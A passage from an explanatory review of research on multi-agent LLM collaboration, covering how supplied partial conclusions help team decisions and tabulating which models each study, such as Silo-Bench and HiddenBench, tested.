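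A stronger model can also help by integrating the facts better. Park and colleagues added correct partial conclusions, but no new key facts, to conversations between Qwen3 agents. This raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model made the final decision, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 evidently drew more of those conclusions itself, though having them written out still helped.

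### Which models the results cover

Many of the best-known results come from models released in 2024 or 2025. The table lists the most recent or most capable models named in each set of results.

| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Silo-Bench | Exact computation in teams | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next |
| HiddenBench | Hidden profiles | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
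| Davidson and colleagues | Mazes | GPT-5, o3 |
| Imel and colleagues | Memory of a discussion | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Withholding and internalization | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Babu and colleagues | Controlled discussion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Gong and colleagues | Added links | Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6 |
| Cadet and colleagues | Two-agent puzzles | GPT-5, Claude 4.0 |
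| Sun, Ren and colleagues | Instructions from a coordinator | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 |
| Park and colleagues | Team decisions from documents | GPT-5.5 |
| Both training studies | Training to collaborate | Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B |

The list has no team results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but only as single models weighing repeated reports. The newest models may well do better in teams, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% in ordinary HiddenBench discussions, compared with 95.4% when given all the facts. That gap is a reason not to assume that models with high single-agent scores will also do well in teams.
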